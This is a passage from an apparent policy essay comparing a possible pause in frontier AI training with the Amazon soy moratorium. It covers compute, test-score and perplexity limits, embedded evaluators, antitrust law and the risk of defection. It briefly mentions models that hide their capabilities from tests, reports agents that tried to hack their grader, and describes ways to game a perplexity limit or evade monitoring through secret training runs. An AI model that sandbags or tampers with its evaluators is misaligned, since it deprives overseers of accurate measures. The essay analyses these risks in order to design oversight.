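| Computing power used in training | Large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity | Use more efficient methods |
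| Results on tests of dangerous capabilities | They measure what people are worried about | Test badly, or train a model that hides what it can do |
| Perplexity | It has tracked progress for years, across very different models | Improve the model after pretraining, or distort the measure |

The simplest limit is on computing power. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. But if training methods become three times as efficient over the next year, a company could stay at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and still build a model that would need 3.6 × 10²⁶ today.

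Alaga and Schuett chose tests because they come closer to the actual danger. Testing has become harder since then. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) points out that during the Hugging Face incident, the agents also tried to hack the system grading them. A limit based on test scores needs a test that the model can't tamper with.

That leaves perplexity, which Pachocki proposed in November 2026. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average of their negative natural logarithms, called the log-perplexity or "loss", is 1.39. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

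Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. But as Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Greenpeace made a more complete demand in its first report on soy.

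Where companies set the first limit would matter a great deal, because progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. If the limit were 0.05 below the log-perplexity of today's best model, companies that would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate would take less than four months at the new one, about as long as Greenpeace needed to win the soy pact.

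Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He also objected that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, so a limit on loss would push companies to do more of it. Good evidence supports this objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning.

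*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. The developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since it might have good technical reasons for either.

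All three still think a perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party ran it, because companies could amend a flawed standard later. That is reasonable, and the soy pact's monitors also changed their methods several times. But a limit on perplexity alone would probably hold back only part of AI progress. Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

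### What outside evaluators can see

Soy monitors could use satellites to check a field without the farmer's permission. Satellites can also find a large data center, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Checking a pause therefore requires people inside the companies.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with ongoing, employee-like access, and urged governments to require the same of its competitors. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators could read training plans and logs, talk to staff and see whether a training run had begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides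 its computing power. Tracking computing power would be especially helpful in a pause, because a secret training run would have to take chips from other uses.

The public would see much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. METR could share its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, since helping competitors speed up would defeat the purpose of a pause. But the redactions also mean that a rival has to trust METR's judgment. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, but not what the material was.

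Even the evaluators were unsure what some of the evidence meant. They also can't inspect companies that don't admit them, or data centers that the host company hasn't told them about. The soy audits had a similar gap for beans that traders bought through intermediaries, but those were a fraction of a harvest, while the AI run that evaluators miss could be the most important one.

### What could a company sell during a pause?

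Soy growers gave up little under the moratorium because they had millions of hectares of cleared land to plant instead. AI companies could similarly make more use of the models they have already trained, by making them cheaper to run, building them into more products and selling them to customers who have barely started to use AI. Stopping training would also free up chips to serve those customers. Some businesses might prefer a model that doesn't change every few months.

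The cost of a pause depends on who joins. Suppose two companies sell similar models and each earns $20 billion a year. If both pause, each still earns $20 billion. If one secretly trains a better model and takes 40% of the other's customers, it gains $8 billion a year at the other's expense. A soy trader that broke the moratorium got some cheaper beans, but not better ones than its competitors had.

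Companies have also borrowed and raised money on the expectation of much better models, so a long pause would hurt their owners even if every rival joined. A perplexity limit would cost them less because companies could continue reinforcement learning, but that would also make the limit less effective at slowing AI down. Companies would need a way to grow that doesn't make their models more dangerous.

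A pause might suit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, and the soy traders had commercial motives too. Altman and Musk still responded favorably to the plan. But companies that are behind will suspect that a limit is meant to keep them there, and they may ask to catch up first.

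### Would a joint limit be legal?

An agreement among rivals not to build better products is close to what competition law exists to prevent. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the defence that competition itself endangered the public. AI companies that agreed to a pause would be making a similar argument.

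AI companies have some ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Each could separately adopt the same published limit, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. Palm oil traders did much the same with their no-deforestation policies. But if a company says it will hold back only as long as its rivals do, a court might still treat that as an agreement. An independent evaluator could collect the sensitive figures so that competitors never exchange them directly. Companies can also lobby together for a law, because American courts generally protect joint requests to the government.

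A government could approve the arrangement. The Defense Production Act, for instance, lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. If a pause depends on such support, a campaign cannot win it from companies alone.

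Governments can also punish companies for accepting limits, as Mato Grosso did with its tax law. In early 2026, the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute was about military use of its models, not the pace of AI development, but an administration that wants rapid progress could put the same kind of pressure on a company that joined a pause. As a large customer, the government also has more influence than most boycotters.

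### The best case for trying

Greenpeace had to persuade traders that they had a problem, but the leaders of AI companies already describe the danger in public. Pachocki has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI has published a possible measure, Anthropic has responded with its own figures, and evaluators are working inside at least one company. In the soy campaign, most of the equivalent work came after the traders signed the moratorium.

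There is not yet a specific agreement for the labs to join, or anyone to broker it. A campaign could ask a few large customers to make their next contracts conditional on a shared limit, as Unilever did with Wilmar, and ask the labs' employees to back the same demand. It could start small. If every leading lab adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, each would lose little, embedded evaluators could check compliance, and the companies would get some practice in trusting one another before they attempted a real pause. The soy pact also started small, as a two-year measure.

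Even a temporary pause could be useful. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. But he calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and prefers a slower pace backed by legislation. He would therefore not sign up to a full stop, though he might well agree to a limited pause.

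A weak voluntary limit could take the pressure off governments, as company pledges may have done for European forest law. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of any real standard probably outweighs this risk. They may be right, as long as campaigners also keep asking for a law.

### Why one defector matters more

Deforestation happens one field at a time, so if companies with 10% of the soy trade ignored the moratorium, they could make it less effective, but the forest protected by the other 90% would still be standing. The danger from AI depends mostly on the most capable model anyone has built, so a pause may protect nobody if one company in ten breaks it.

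Suppose each company in a pause has a 5% chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With three companies, the chance that at least one breaks it that year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With ten, it is about 40%. Adding members made the soy pact stronger because it left farmers fewer buyers. Adding members to an AI pause would bring more of the industry under the limit, but it would also raise the chance that at least one company cheats.

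A company that broke the limit could also make up lost time quickly. Researchers would keep finding better training methods during a pause even if nobody used them, and Larsen and colleagues warn that the company could apply them all at once. They would therefore restrict research on such methods too, but that research would be harder to monitor than a training run. Forest clearing, by contrast, resumes gradually. A farmer has to cut the trees, prepare the soil and wait for a crop, and satellites can record each step.

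One breach wouldn't always be decisive. A large training run takes time and many chips, so the other companies could respond if they found out early enough. They would have much less time to respond if the new model could speed up AI research.

The soy pact also gave traders leverage over farmers that customers would not have over an AI company. Farmers earn nothing from soy until somebody buys it, so at every harvest the traders could penalize a farmer who had planted on barred land. A company that secretly trained a powerful model could keep it off the market and use it to build the next one. By the time customers had a product to boycott, the company would already have used the model they wanted to prevent.
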